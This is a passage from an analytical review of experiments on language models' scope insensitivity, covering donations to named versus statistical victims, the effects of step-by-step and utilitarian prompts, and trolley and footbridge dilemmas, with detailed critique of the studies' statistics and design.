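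The logarithm of the number of victims explained 6 per cent of the variance in gifts. This share is low partly because the models differed greatly in how much they gave overall, which adds variance that the number of victims can't explain. Even so, the average gifts for the fewest and the most victims were about one standard deviation apart. The number of victims explained 33 per cent of the variance for Meta's LLaMA 3 70B and none for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B or IBM's Granite 3.3 8B.

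Part of the fall may come from the loss of a name, because the bare appeal for one child names her as Amara, aged 6, and the appeal for ten victims names no one. The missing name probably doesn't explain the whole fall. The average gift across the experiment was about $2.86, so if each number of victims had equally many trials, the average for the four middle numbers was about $2.88. On that assumption, more than half of the 91-cent fall came between those middle numbers and three million, and the loss of a name is unlikely to have caused that part.

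A more basic problem is that the appeal gives the number of hungry children, not the number the gift would help. Five dollars buys about the same amount of food whether ten children need it or three million do. A careful donor could therefore give the same sum every time, and the elasticity of 0 would not be a mistake. Giving less when more children are hungry is harder to defend, unless the donor thinks a small gift is more likely to be decisive for one child. A better test would vary the stated number of children that the same donation would save, for example one or a hundred.

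Experiment 7 gives a baseline for how models respond to the number of victims, but it did not vary reasoning, so it doesn't test whether reasoning would correct that response. The models wrote their donation first and a brief explanation last, so the explanation could not affect the amount. One of the sixteen models, DeepSeek-R1, was trained to reason, but its answers are averaged with the others. Raiyan tested step-by-step prompts in a separate experiment, which compared named with statistical victims.

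### One child, eight children and millions

Experiment 8 compared one sick child with a group of eight and varied how much detail the appeal gave about them. With no identifying details, the single child received $3.33 on average and the group $3.13. With names, ages and short life stories, the averages were $3.598 and $3.594, which Raiyan calls "perfect quantity neglect". The elasticities are −0.03 without the details and almost exactly 0 with them.

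The last two averages are very close. The reported test implies a standard error of about five cents, so a true difference of more than about ten cents would be surprising. However, the test treats some 2,000 answers as independent although they come from repeated runs of the same 16 models, so the real margin is wider. Some models could also have given more to the group and others less, which an average would not show. Raiyan found that identification raised gifts to groups slightly more than gifts to single children, with a Cohen's d of 0.38 against 0.25. Kogut and Ritov had found the opposite in people, for whom identification raised generosity only toward a single child.

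Eight children need more treatment than one, so here an appeal for eight calls for more money. But a donor with only $5 can't pay for the treatment in either case, and might reasonably give the same amount whether the appeal is for one child or eight, and leave the rest to others.

In Experiment 4, models saw the appeal for Rokia, the statistics about hunger affecting millions, or both together. When they saw only one, Rokia received $2.94 and the statistical victims $2.78. Raiyan reports that joint evaluation halves the identifiable victim effect, from a d of 0.14 to 0.07. But the second figure compares the group that saw only Rokia with the group that saw both appeals, not the two causes when models judged them side by side. When the models divided $5, they gave Rokia $2.47 and the general fund $1.28 and kept $1.31. The gap in Rokia's favour was 16 cents in separate evaluation and $1.19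 when the models compared the two directly.

Kogut and Ritov's participants, by contrast, mostly chose the seven children over the one. The two tests are not equivalent, because Rokia differs from the general fund in her name, her story and the promise that the money will reach her, as well as in the number of victims. The Rokia result can't be used to calculate an elasticity, but it shows that presenting two causes side by side is not enough to make models favour the larger one.

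### The five-dollar cap and the persona

The $5 cap limits how much sensitivity to numbers these experiments could have found. Even a model that gave $1 for one child and $5 for three million would have an elasticity of only 0.11. In Experiment 8, the average gift to a single fully described child was $3.60, so an increase to the full $5 for eight children would give an elasticity of 0.16. In Raiyan's first experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's LLaMA 3 8B Instruct always gave the $5 maximum. Granite's gifts were also close to the maximum in that experiment, which could explain why the number of victims made no difference to them in Experiment 7. Qwen3's gifts averaged between $3 and $4.50, so its flat response is harder to attribute to the cap.

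The money is also hypothetical, and a model would have no other use for it even if it were real. A person who gives away $3 of $5 can spend the other $2 on lunch, but when a model "keeps" $2, it may only be copying what a moderately generous person would write.

The instructions in Experiments 2 to 10 encouraged that kind of copying. A system prompt told the model that it was a participant in a behavioural economics study and should answer "as a person would". A model that follows this instruction well should neglect numbers if it has learned that people do. It may also recognise the study, because Raiyan adapted Rokia's story from the original, and models could nearly always define the identifiable victim effect when asked. Alexander and Kling tried to prevent such recall by leaving out the published name of their water-quality scale.

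Instructions like this can greatly change what models do. In one version of the tractor game, Brazilek and colleagues told models that their crew would be scored partly on morality. Five of the six reasoning models then ran over fewer than 6 per cent of the animals. Without that instruction, all six ran over more than 84 per cent. Raiyan's first experiment included prompts with no persona and prompts that made the model an adviser, but the experiments that varied the number of victims included neither. Repeating Experiment 7 with the adviser prompt would help separate the model's own judgment from its imitation of a survey participant.

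The length of a description also affects spending. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred what models would pay for features such as a harbour view. A longer description of the view almost doubled the amount for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. In Experiment 8, the full description of the eight children is more than twice as long as that of the single child. If length also raises gifts to children, the larger number of children could itself have reduced gifts, even though the averages were equal.

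### Why the answers might be flat

The most obvious explanation is that models learn this pattern from people. The essay *Scope Insensitivity* describes a case similar to the birds, in which Toronto residents would pay little more to clean up all the polluted lakes in Ontario than those in one part of it. It attributes such answers to people picturing a single exhausted bird soaked in oil, whatever the number. Text by people who think this way could teach a model that appeals for one child and for a million attract similar donations. But the training text also includes essays like *Scope Insensitivity*, which treat the pattern as an error.

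Marks and Vollberg provide some evidence that models' responses are already flat before developers train them to be helpful. They had a base model, which has only learned to continue text, rate how winning or losing small sums would feel. Its ratings rose very little with the amount, with an exponent of about 0.07. They tested only one base model, used an earlier version of the prompts, and varied amounts of money rather than numbers of lives.

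Raiyan explains the donations partly by the models' simulated feelings, because the models' ratings of their own distress predicted how much they gave. However, the models chose the donation amounts before writing the ratings, so the written ratings can't have caused the donations. Both the donations and the ratings could come from the same learned idea of how a distressed donor behaves.

Another explanation is that a model judging one case alone has nothing to compare it with. It reads that 100,000 children are hungry, but nothing in the prompt indicates how much it should give for 1,000. In a second study by Marks and Vollberg, two models rated how it would feel to discover that they owned a stock that had risen or fallen by a given percentage. The exponents were 0.26 to 0.43 when the models rated each change separately, 0.52 to 0.68 when earlier ratings were visible, and 0.98 to 0.99 when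 the models rated all the changes together. GPT-3.5's answers about the company were also no longer flat when it gave them all in one conversation.

If missing comparisons are the problem, reasoning could help by supplying them. Before naming a sum for 100,000 children, a model could write down what it would give for 100 and for 10,000, though an ordinary request for reasoning may not prompt it to do this. Comparison also seems to help most when the options differ only in a number. In Experiment 4, the options differed in many other ways, and the models favoured Rokia.

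A third possibility is that models represent large numbers poorly internally. *Count Me If You Can*, by Bai and Mehrotra, studied two models of about 30 billion parameters that counted accurately at first but failed as the count grew. In the models' activations, the internal values they compute while processing text, neighbouring large counts were three to six times closer together than neighbouring small ones. Even when a model gave a wrong answer, the correct count could still be recovered from its activations. Disabling some components in the late layers improved accuracy on large counts by up to 20 per cent. This resembles scope insensitivity in one respect, since the network holds information about quantity that isn't reflected in its answer.

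More reasoning barely improves this kind of counting. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan asked more than a hundred model variants to count repeated symbols, such as a long row of the letter "a". Each was accurate up to some limit and then began to guess, often with round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. Reasoning versions often wrote several times as much text as the ordinary versions, but their limits were only slightly higher, and sometimes lower.

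However, counting symbols is a very different task from reading a number. To count a row of letters, a model has to keep a running total across many identical items, and it can't recover the total from later text if it loses track. The written number 3,000,000 gives the total in a few characters, which the model can copy, compare or multiply. Neither counting study tested whether written numbers are compressed in the same way or whether compression affects how much a model would spend. A failure to count is very unlikely to explain the result of Experiment 8, where the full description of the group gives the number of children as 8.

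## Step-by-step prompts and donations to named or statistical victims

Experiment 6 of Raiyan's study is the main evidence on how step-by-step prompts affect charitable giving. It varied the reasoning instructions and whether the appeal described one named child or gave statistics about hunger. It did not vary the number of victims within either kind of appeal, so it measures partiality to a named child rather than sensitivity to numbers.

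### Four prompts and two appeals

Across 8,238 trials, the same sixteen models decided how much of $5 to donate. They read either about a named child such as Rokia or about food shortages affecting millions of people in Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia. One version of the prompt said nothing about reasoning. The other three told the model to "think step-by-step" before answering and gave it a list of things to think about:

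- The standard prompt listed what the donation would achieve, "how many people could be helped" and how to spend charitable money most effectively.
- The empathetic prompt listed how the victims feel, "what their daily life is like" and how a donation would change their lives.
- The utilitarian prompt listed "the expected number of lives saved per dollar", the cost-effectiveness of the aid and how to maximise total welfare.

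The table shows the average donations and, in brackets, the change from the prompt without reasoning. Cohen's d is the average donation to the named child minus the average donation to statistical victims, divided by the pooled standard deviation of the donations.

| Prompt | Named child | Statistical victims | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Standard | $3.26 (+0.26) | $2.84 (+0.01) | 0.41 |
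| Empathetic | $3.51 (+0.51) | $3.22 (+0.39) | 0.28 |
| Utilitarian | $3.15 (+0.15) | $3.23 (+0.40) | −0.05 |

Raiyan emphasises that the standard prompt nearly tripled the identifiable victim effect, from 0.15 to 0.41. Almost all of that change came from the average gift to the named child, which rose by 26 cents. The average gift to the statistical victims rose by only one cent, even though the prompt mentions how many people could be helped. The utilitarian prompt raised the average gift by 40 cents for the statistical victims and 15 cents for the child, leaving a small, non-significant difference in favour of the statistical victims (p = .18).

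The utilitarian and empathetic prompts raised gifts to the statistical victims by almost the same amount. They differed in their effect on the gift to the child, which rose by 51 cents under the empathetic prompt. The utilitarian prompt made models even-handed by raising both gifts, but the child's by less.

Deliberation affected people differently in the experiments by Small and colleagues. Doing arithmetic or learning about the bias roughly halved gifts to the girl and did not increase gifts to the statistical victims. Raiyan predicted that the standard and utilitarian prompts would produce a similar "calculated callousness", but neither prompt lowered the average gift to any victim.

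Reasoning makes some models less generous in other settings. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, an ordinary model, with the reasoning-trained o1 in economic games, and found that reasoning reduced cooperation. In one of these, the public goods game, players pay into a common pot that benefits everybody, and working through the payoffs shows that each player does best by letting the others pay. Raiyan's prompts instead directed the models' attention to the victims and what a donation could do for them, so the effect of reasoning on generosity probably depends on what the model reasons about.

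The size of the change in Experiment 6 is less certain than it appears in the table. The control group in Raiyan's Experiment 2 had the same role, the same question and no reasoning prompt, and it gave 36 cents more to the named child than to the statistical victims. That is about twice the 17 cents in Experiment 6 and close to the 42 cents under the standard prompt. Experiment 2 also asked models whether they knew about the identifiable victim effect, which may have influenced them. In addition, the degrees of freedom in Experiment 6's main statistical test imply about 7,200 trials, roughly a thousand fewer than reported, and Raiyan does not explain the difference.

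An average rise of 26 cents could mean that all sixteen models became slightly more generous to the child, or that four of them gave a dollar more. Raiyan describes only three models' results under the standard prompt. LLaMA 3 70B Instruct gave the child the full $5 almost every time. Its d of 6.37 is meaningless because the calculation divides by the standard deviation, which was close to zero. IBM's Granite had a d of exactly 0. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, strongly favoured the statistical victims, with a d of −1.10.

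### Whether the models reasoned before choosing

It is unclear how much the models reasoned before choosing a donation. The step-by-step prompt still required the usual format, with the donation first and a brief explanation last, so a model that followed the format chose its donation before writing any reasoning. Other models may have written their reasoning first and then filled in the format, and Raiyan's software could still find the donation in these longer responses. Raiyan does not report how often this happened.

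The group without a reasoning prompt can still include reasoning, because DeepSeek-R1 writes a chain of thought without being asked and several of the other models can too. For a model that reasons anyway, Experiment 6 compares unguided reasoning with reasoning about a list of assigned topics.

If few models reasoned before choosing, the prompts may have worked through their wording alone. For example, a mention of suffering, or of lives saved per dollar, could change a donation. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) found a large effect of wording when a model divided a sum between itself and another player. The model gave away an average of 49.1 per cent when the prompt gave it a generous persona, and 22.1 per cent when an otherwise identical prompt gave it a selfish one. That difference is far larger than any in Experiment 6.

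### The emotional-elaboration hypothesis

Raiyan conjectures that the standard prompt has its effect through "autoregressive emotional scaffolding". On this account, once a model has written one sympathetic sentence about Rokia, it is more likely to write another, so sympathy has built up by the time it names a sum. Statistics give the model less to sympathise with at the start. Raiyan did not analyse the chains of thought, so the only evidence for this explanation is how the donations changed.

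Some of that evidence fits this explanation. The empathetic prompt asks for sympathetic writing, and it raised gifts to the child most. It also raised gifts to the statistical victims, perhaps because imagining their daily lives produces sympathetic text that figures alone do not. But step-by-step reasoning evidently doesn't build sympathy for the named child in GPT-OSS-20B, which favoured the statistical victims. The explanation also can't apply to any model that wrote its donation before its reasoning.

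An explanation that relies less on emotion fits the averages just as well. The standard prompt includes a question about the donation's impact, and the appeal for Rokia includes a direct answer: the money will change her life for the better, through food, education and medical care. The statistical appeal describes the scale of the problem, including more than 11 million Ethiopians who need food, which makes the effect of $5 seem negligible. Unemotional reasoning about impact could therefore lead a model to give more to Rokia but not to the others. Adding the same promise of impact to the statistical appeal would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the standard prompt then raised both donations equally, the clearer promise in Rokia's appeal probably caused the original difference.

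The closest related research concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret information in a way that supports what one already believes. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) splits a model's reasoning into two stages:

P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R).

For a donation, Q is the appeal, R is the chain of thought and A is the amount donated. The first factor on the right is the probability that the model writes a particular chain of thought, and the second is the probability that it then donates a particular amount. A prior belief may affect both. A model that already favors Rokia could write mostly about her needs, and could then also donate more than the reasons it wrote support.

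Raiyan's hypothesis also implies that the lean grows with each sentence of reasoning. An experimenter could test this by cutting off the same chain of thought after one sentence, then two, then three, and asking the model each time how much it would donate. If the hypothesis is right, the gap between donations to the child and to the statistical victims should widen as the chain gets longer.

Some evidence also suggests that long reasoning need not entrench a first impression. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models logic problems in which later information can overturn an earlier conclusion. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and problem type. Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode had almost none on one of the two types, and it stuck to its earlier conclusions less than any other model on both. However, these problems have right answers, and they varied neither victims nor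 money. New information in a logic problem can show that a conclusion no longer follows, but the appeal for Rokia contains nothing that would show a model it is giving her too much.

### What the utilitarian prompt tells the model

The utilitarian prompt removed the average gap, and Raiyan recommends building similar instructions into systems that allocate aid. However, the prompt sets the greatest total welfare as the standard, which excludes special concern for a named child. A model that treats the two appeals alike may therefore just be following instructions.

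The appeals support this objection. Answering the prompt requires the expected number of lives saved per dollar, but neither appeal includes information about what a dollar buys or how many lives it saves, so a model can't calculate the answer from them. It has to make up a figure, recall one from its training, or rely on what it has learned about utilitarians, who usually side with the larger number.

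Models also seem to behave more fairly when they can tell what a test is about. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 between people who needed help with rent, medical bills or education. When the appeals in a prompt differed only in the claimants' names, the models overwhelmingly split the money equally, and the disparity between racial groups was $36. When the appeals also told different stories, which disguised the purpose of the test, the disparity was $121. Lukk did not vary the amount of reasoning or the number of people in need. However, a prompt about maximising welfare makes the purpose of a charity experiment fairly obvious, so the models in Experiment 6 might be less even-handed if the purpose were harder to guess.

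However, telling a model to be even-handed doesn't always remove its preference for a named victim. In Raiyan's Experiment 3, one prompt included the claim that people irrationally give more to identifiable victims and the instruction to "try to be consistent and rational". The models still favoured the named child (d = 0.27), even though this prompt comes closer to stating the desired answer than the utilitarian prompt does. Perhaps a list of specific things to consider changes donations more than a general instruction to be rational.

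An experimenter could check whether a model is calculating by changing the facts so that a donation does more good if it goes to the named child, though nobody seems to have done this. Suppose that $5 would feed Rokia for a month, but would feed a child for only a week if it went to the general fund. A model that uses the utilitarian prompt to calculate should now give more to Rokia, while one that has merely learned to associate utilitarian language with large groups would not.

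An aid agency that has already decided to save as many lives per dollar as possible may not care about the difference, since it only wants the model to apply that standard. The standard prompt is the better test of whether reasoning by itself makes models less partial, and it made them more partial. Even that prompt is not neutral, because it mentions numbers and effectiveness. Experiment 6 had no prompt that only asked the model to think step by step.

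The utilitarian prompt might not raise a model's elasticity either, since a model that always gives $3 would also treat the two appeals alike. Raiyan did not combine the prompt with the victim counts of Experiment 7, which would have tested this.

### Arithmetic and feelings

Experiment 5 used the priming task from Study 4 of Small and colleagues, which Raiyan misattributes to their Study 2. In 3,701 trials, the models first received either five arithmetic problems or five questions about feelings, for example about holding a newborn kitten. The experiment varied the kind of thinking the prime encouraged and whether the victim was named, but not the number of victims.

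The models gave the named child an average of $3.35 after the feeling questions and $2.84 after the arithmetic. For the statistical victims, the difference was only about ten cents. Like Study 4, the experiment had no unprimed group.

The group without a reasoning prompt in Experiment 6 had the same role and the same question, so it serves as a rough baseline. It gave the child $3.00, which suggests that the feeling questions raised the donation by 35 cents and the arithmetic lowered it by 16 cents. Combining the averages that Raiyan reports gives the child an advantage over the statistical victims of about 49 cents after the feeling questions, 8 cents after the arithmetic, and 17 cents in the baseline group.

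The arithmetic result comes closest to the human pattern in these experiments, but the fall in donations to the child is small and depends on comparing two experiments. The required format had no line for answers to the arithmetic problems, so some models may not have solved them. The feeling questions mention babies and reunions with loved ones just before an appeal about a child, so they could affect the donation by association alone.

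The paper's table of debiasing strategies makes the arithmetic look much more powerful than this. According to the table, it cut the identifiable victim effect by 84 per cent, from a d of 0.51 to 0.08. But the 0.51 compares gifts to the named child after the two primes, while the 0.08 appears to compare gifts to the named child with gifts to the statistical victims after arithmetic. The reduction should be measured from the effect without a prime. If that effect was about 0.15, as in Experiment 6, the arithmetic roughly halved it.

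The table's entry for teaching models about the bias has a similar fault. The gap widened after the lesson, but the table shows a fall from 0.35 to 0.19 because the 0.19 measures the drop in donations to statistical victims. The entries for the utilitarian and empathetic prompts use the same measure for both figures. The table leaves out the standard prompt, which increased the effect most.

### Do reasoning-trained models reverse the effect?

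Raiyan also claims that models specialised for reasoning reverse the identifiable victim effect. The claim comes from Experiment 1, which varied whether the victim was named, the model's role and the wording of the question. It did not vary the number of victims or the amount of reasoning, so the evidence consists of differences between models. Across all sixteen models, Raiyan reports average gifts of $4.06 to the named child and $3.79 to the statistical victims (d = 0.22).

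The next table shows the models most relevant to the claim. The temperature setting controls how random a model's word choices are. At 0, the model almost always picks the most likely next word.

| Model | Named child | Statistical victims | d overall | d at temperature 0 | d at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | 0 | −0.53 |
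| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $3.15 | $3.30 | −0.19 | 0 | −0.22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The best evidence for the claim comes from the two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as the original V3, so they have more in common than most pairs of models. V3 favoured the named child and R1 favoured the statistical victims. R1 gave less than V3 to both, $1.52 less to the child and 51 cents less to the statistical victims, which resembles the human pattern. But the models' training also differed in other ways, which could explain some or all of the difference in donations.

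GPT-5.2 shows the strongest reversal, but it may not have been reasoning. Raiyan does not report any model's reasoning setting, and OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.2*, lists the default reasoning effort as "none". According to a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature setting at that default, while reasoning models generally do not. Raiyan set the temperature, and GPT-5.2's donations differed greatly between the two temperatures, which suggests that it was running without reasoning. However, Raiyan seems to have used the hosting service Replicate for this model, and Replicate's default could differ from OpenAI's. For the earlier GPT-5, Replicate sets reasoning effort to "minimal".

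GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 can also reason before they answer, and all of them favoured the named child. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B did so more strongly than any other model in the experiment. Raiyan labels only R1 as a reasoning model, which makes the contrast between R1 and the other models look clearer than it is. Without knowing the reasoning settings, we can't tell how many of these four models wrote a chain of thought. If they all did, reasoning-trained models don't generally reverse the effect, but the results from any that didn't are not evidence about reasoning.

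Several models' preferences changed with temperature. GPT-5.2 favoured the child at temperature 0 and the statistical victims at 0.7, and GPT-OSS-120B did the opposite. No model favoured the statistical victims at both temperatures.

The averages also suggest that Experiment 1 has far fewer independent observations than trials. At temperature 0.7, most models had 100 trials, 50 with each kind of appeal. An average of 50 whole-dollar gifts can be any multiple of 2 cents, yet for all thirteen models with 100 trials, both averages are multiples of 20 cents. This would happen if each model was given five versions of an appeal ten times each and donated the same amount each time it got the same version. Either the models were very consistent or the repeated runs were not independent. Either way, the repeats add almost no information about how a model would respond to a sixth version.

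The uniform repeats weaken the evidence for the reported reversals. At temperature 0.7, GPT-5.2 gave the child $3.00 and the statistical victims $4.00. Counting five observations on each side, the difference has a p-value of about .06. R1's difference of 40 cents has a p-value of about .5, so it could easily be chance. Kimi K2.5's large positive effect comes from only 35 trials. Experiment 6 may have the same weakness, since it works out to about 65 trials per model in each of the eight groups, or five versions of the appeal run thirteen times. If those repeats were as uniform, the experiment's very small p-values are also misleading. Raiyan lists the paper as under review, and no independent replication seems to have appeared.

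Training other than reasoning training could also explain why models differ. Raiyan found a d of 1.38 for LLaMA 3 70B Instruct, which Meta trained to be a helpful assistant, and 0.47 for the base model without that training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern on survey questions about values in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*. Models tended to give kinder, safer and more socially approved answers than human respondents, and instruction tuning increased this tendency in four of the five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 tested. Training a model to be helpful may therefore affect its donations to a named child more than training it to reason.

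Li and colleagues also compared the same models with reasoning on and off, which Experiment 1 did not do. The benevolent lean was smaller with reasoning on in all three models they tested (GLM-5, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), though it did not disappear. Their questions did not involve donations or different numbers of victims. Raiyan's step-by-step prompts, however, all raised gifts to the named child. If turning reasoning on also reduces charitable giving, the topics that those prompts told the models to think about would be a likelier cause of the increase than the reasoning itself.

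## Trolley dilemmas and the number of people saved

Researchers can use trolley dilemmas to study numerical sensitivity because the dilemmas state how many people will die under each option, but most use a single pair of numbers, five people saved and one killed. A model's answer depends both on how readily it acts at all and on how much the numbers affect it, and researchers can't separate these two influences with only one ratio.

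### Readiness to act and sensitivity to numbers

Suppose that an action saves some people and kills others. Write the chance that a model takes it as

P(act) = logistic(α + β ln(saved / killed)),

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. When the action saves as many people as it kills, the logarithm is zero and only α matters, so α measures readiness to act. A strong rule against killing lowers it, and a habit of agreeing with whatever the user proposes raises it. β is numerical sensitivity: it measures how quickly the chance of acting rises as the ratio improves.

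The table shows three invented models that all pull the lever 99 per cent of the time in the usual dilemma.

| Model | α | β | Saves 5, kills 1 | Saves 5, kills 4 | Saves 1, kills 1 | Saves 1, kills 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 99% | 92% | 88% | 23% |
| C | 0 | 3.2 | 99% | 67% | 50% | 1% |

Model A would kill five people to save one as readily as one to save five, while Model C would almost never kill five to save one. If an experimenter gave any of the models the usual dilemma 100 times, there would be at least a 50% chance that it would answer yes every time. That result would show that α + 1.61β is large (1.61 is the natural logarithm of five), but it would not determine β.

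β is also different from elasticity, because it depends on how consistently a model answers as well as on how it values lives. If reasoning only made a model's answers less random, α and β would grow by the same factor. The curve would become steeper, but the model would still be evenly split at the same ratio, e^(−α/β).

The problem of the unknown β also arises with real models. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 27 trolley problems from a public online collection to 14 models, some with reasoning and some without. Every model pulled the lever to save five people when this killed one person, and also when it killed four. A model would give these answers whether it always pulled the lever or always minimised deaths.

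Among the millions of people who voted on the same two problems, 73 per cent would kill one person and 68 per cent would kill four. Those figures imply a β of only about 0.17. The estimate is rough because the second problem received about 680,000 fewer votes and many voters had presumably just answered the first.

Ding and colleagues also found that versions of Qwen and Gemini with reasoning pulled the lever 7 percentage points more often than versions without it, or about two more pulls in a set of 27 problems. Many of the problems concern bribes, lobsters or the Mona Lisa rather than different numbers of people, so we can infer little about β from the increase.

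### The claim that reasoning makes models utilitarian

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) make the best-known claim about reasoning and trolley dilemmas in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* They compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o1-mini, asking each for advice 1,000 times on the trolley problem and 1,000 times on the footbridge dilemma. The prompt named the dilemma without describing it, asked whether the user should act, and required a yes or no and the number of people who would die.

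On the trolley problem, o1-mini's answer was yes 99.2 per cent of the time and GPT-4o's 41.5 per cent. On the footbridge problem, the figures were 40.1 per cent and zero. Pfeffer and colleagues suggested that logically smarter models might be more susceptible to "the moral arithmetic of utilitarianism". But they never varied the number of people at stake, so their results can't show whether the models' answers depended on it. Their only test of reasoning was a comparison between two models that also differ in other ways.

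In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment with two ordinary models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning-trained ones, o3 and o3-mini, again making 1,000 requests per model and dilemma. On the trolley problem, 30.3 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were yes, compared with 87.2 per cent of o3's and 100 per cent of o3-mini's. These results fit the original claim, but 99.2 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's answers were also yes, even though it had no reasoning training.

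Himmelreich then tried other wordings, with 100 requests for each: reversing the order of "yes" and "no", describing the scenario in full, and asking whether the act was morally permissible instead of whether the user should do it. The table gives the percentage of yes answers.

| Dilemma and model | Original | Order reversed | Described | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
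| Trolley, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge, o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

All four models almost always pull the lever when the prompt describes the trolley problem. Himmelreich concludes that reasoning makes answers to this dilemma more decisive and less dependent on wording, rather than more utilitarian. He attributes GPT-4o's low score under the original wording to safety training, because 69 per cent of its answers to that wording were refusals or evasions.

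Refusals don't seem to be the whole explanation. In his supplementary results, when asked "Should you pull the lever?", GPT-4o refused or evaded only 3 per cent of the time but said no 59 per cent of the time. So the wording changed which answer GPT-4o gave as well as whether it answered.

GPT-4o-mini is also a weaker counterexample than its perfect score suggests. When Himmelreich swapped the labels, so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, GPT-4o-mini still said yes 91 per cent of the time, so its earlier answers may have reflected a preference for the word "yes". After the same swap, the reasoning-trained models still chose to pull the lever, o3-mini every time and o3 89 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, o3 mostly refused to answer. GPT-4o's jump from 14 to 100 per cent when the wording changed is stronger evidence against a utilitarian effect of reasoning, because the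 model had no reasoning training.

GPT-4o's yes rate also fell from 30 to 14 per cent in nine days under the original prompt and with the same model version. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed the safety filters around the model. A researcher who compares models on a single day could mistake a change like this for an effect of reasoning.

The choice of o1-mini may have mattered too, because its strong preference for saving more people may be peculiar to that model. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested OpenAI's models on self-driving car dilemmas in which group sizes did vary. It scored each model's preference for the larger group from 0 (size made no difference) to 1 (the model always spared the larger group). o1-mini scored about 1.0. The GPT-4o family scored around 0.7, close to people, and the larger reasoning-trained model, o1, behaved much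 like GPT-4o.

### Pushing the man off the footbridge

The footbridge results are better evidence that reasoning-trained models answer differently from ordinary models. When the prompt described the scene, o3-mini endorsed the push 71 per cent of the time and o3 43 per cent, and neither ordinary model ever did. Himmelreich calls the original footbridge finding "partially confirmed".

The confirmation depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Under the original prompt, o3-mini, the closest successor to o1-mini, refused 88.5 per cent of the 1,000 requests and answered yes to only 3.4 per cent. The earlier o1-mini had refused about a third, and in 28 cases it treated the dilemma as a real crisis and directed the user to mental health services. When the prompt asked about permissibility instead, o3 almost stopped refusing, but nearly all its answers were no. GPT-4o-mini, which wouldn't advise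 pushing, answered that pushing was permissible 92 per cent of the time.

Reasoning did not make models more decisive in the footbridge case either. GPT-4o answered no to at least 97 per cent of the requests under every wording, while the reasoning-trained models' answers were more mixed. The trolley and footbridge cases both involve five lives and one death, so the numbers can't explain why GPT-4o always acts in the first and almost never in the second. Its α is presumably much lower when saving people requires pushing somebody.

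The footbridge dilemma would be a good place to measure β in the reasoning-trained models, because they give mixed answers to it and their rate of endorsement could rise or fall. o3-mini's rate of 71 per cent means that α + 1.61β is about 0.9. If β is 0, o3-mini should still endorse the push 71 per cent of the time, whether it saves two people or 50. If β is 1, the rate should be about 50 per cent for two people and 96 per cent for 50. Trémolière and Bonnefon varied the ratio in this way with people, and doing so in Himmelreich's described version would only require replacing "five" with another number.

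A model's frequent yes answers to sacrificing someone may not reflect much concern for the greater good. Himmelreich cites research by Guy Kahane and colleagues in which people's willingness to sacrifice somebody was associated with egocentric or antisocial attitudes rather than impartial concern for everyone. In the equation, such a person has a high α because harming the victim troubles them less, but their β could have any value.

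### Models that deliberate together

Discussion also makes models more willing to sacrifice people. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), six models rated how acceptable various sacrifices were, first alone and then after six rounds of discussion in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups gave higher ratings than the models did alone in personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge, but the ratings did not change significantly in impersonal ones. The models reasoned in both conditions, so the experiment compares solitary reasoning with discussion.

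To find out why the ratings rose, Keshmirian and colleagues used a questionnaire that separates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral rules and a preference for doing nothing. An earlier study had traced the effect of group discussion in people to sensitivity to consequences. The results for models are hard to interpret. With all six models pooled, ratings rose significantly only where acting had the better outcome and broke no rule (p = .045). Keshmirian and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to outcomes, but in the abstract they write that the models differ from people and attribute the models' shift to weaker concern for rules or greater impartiality.

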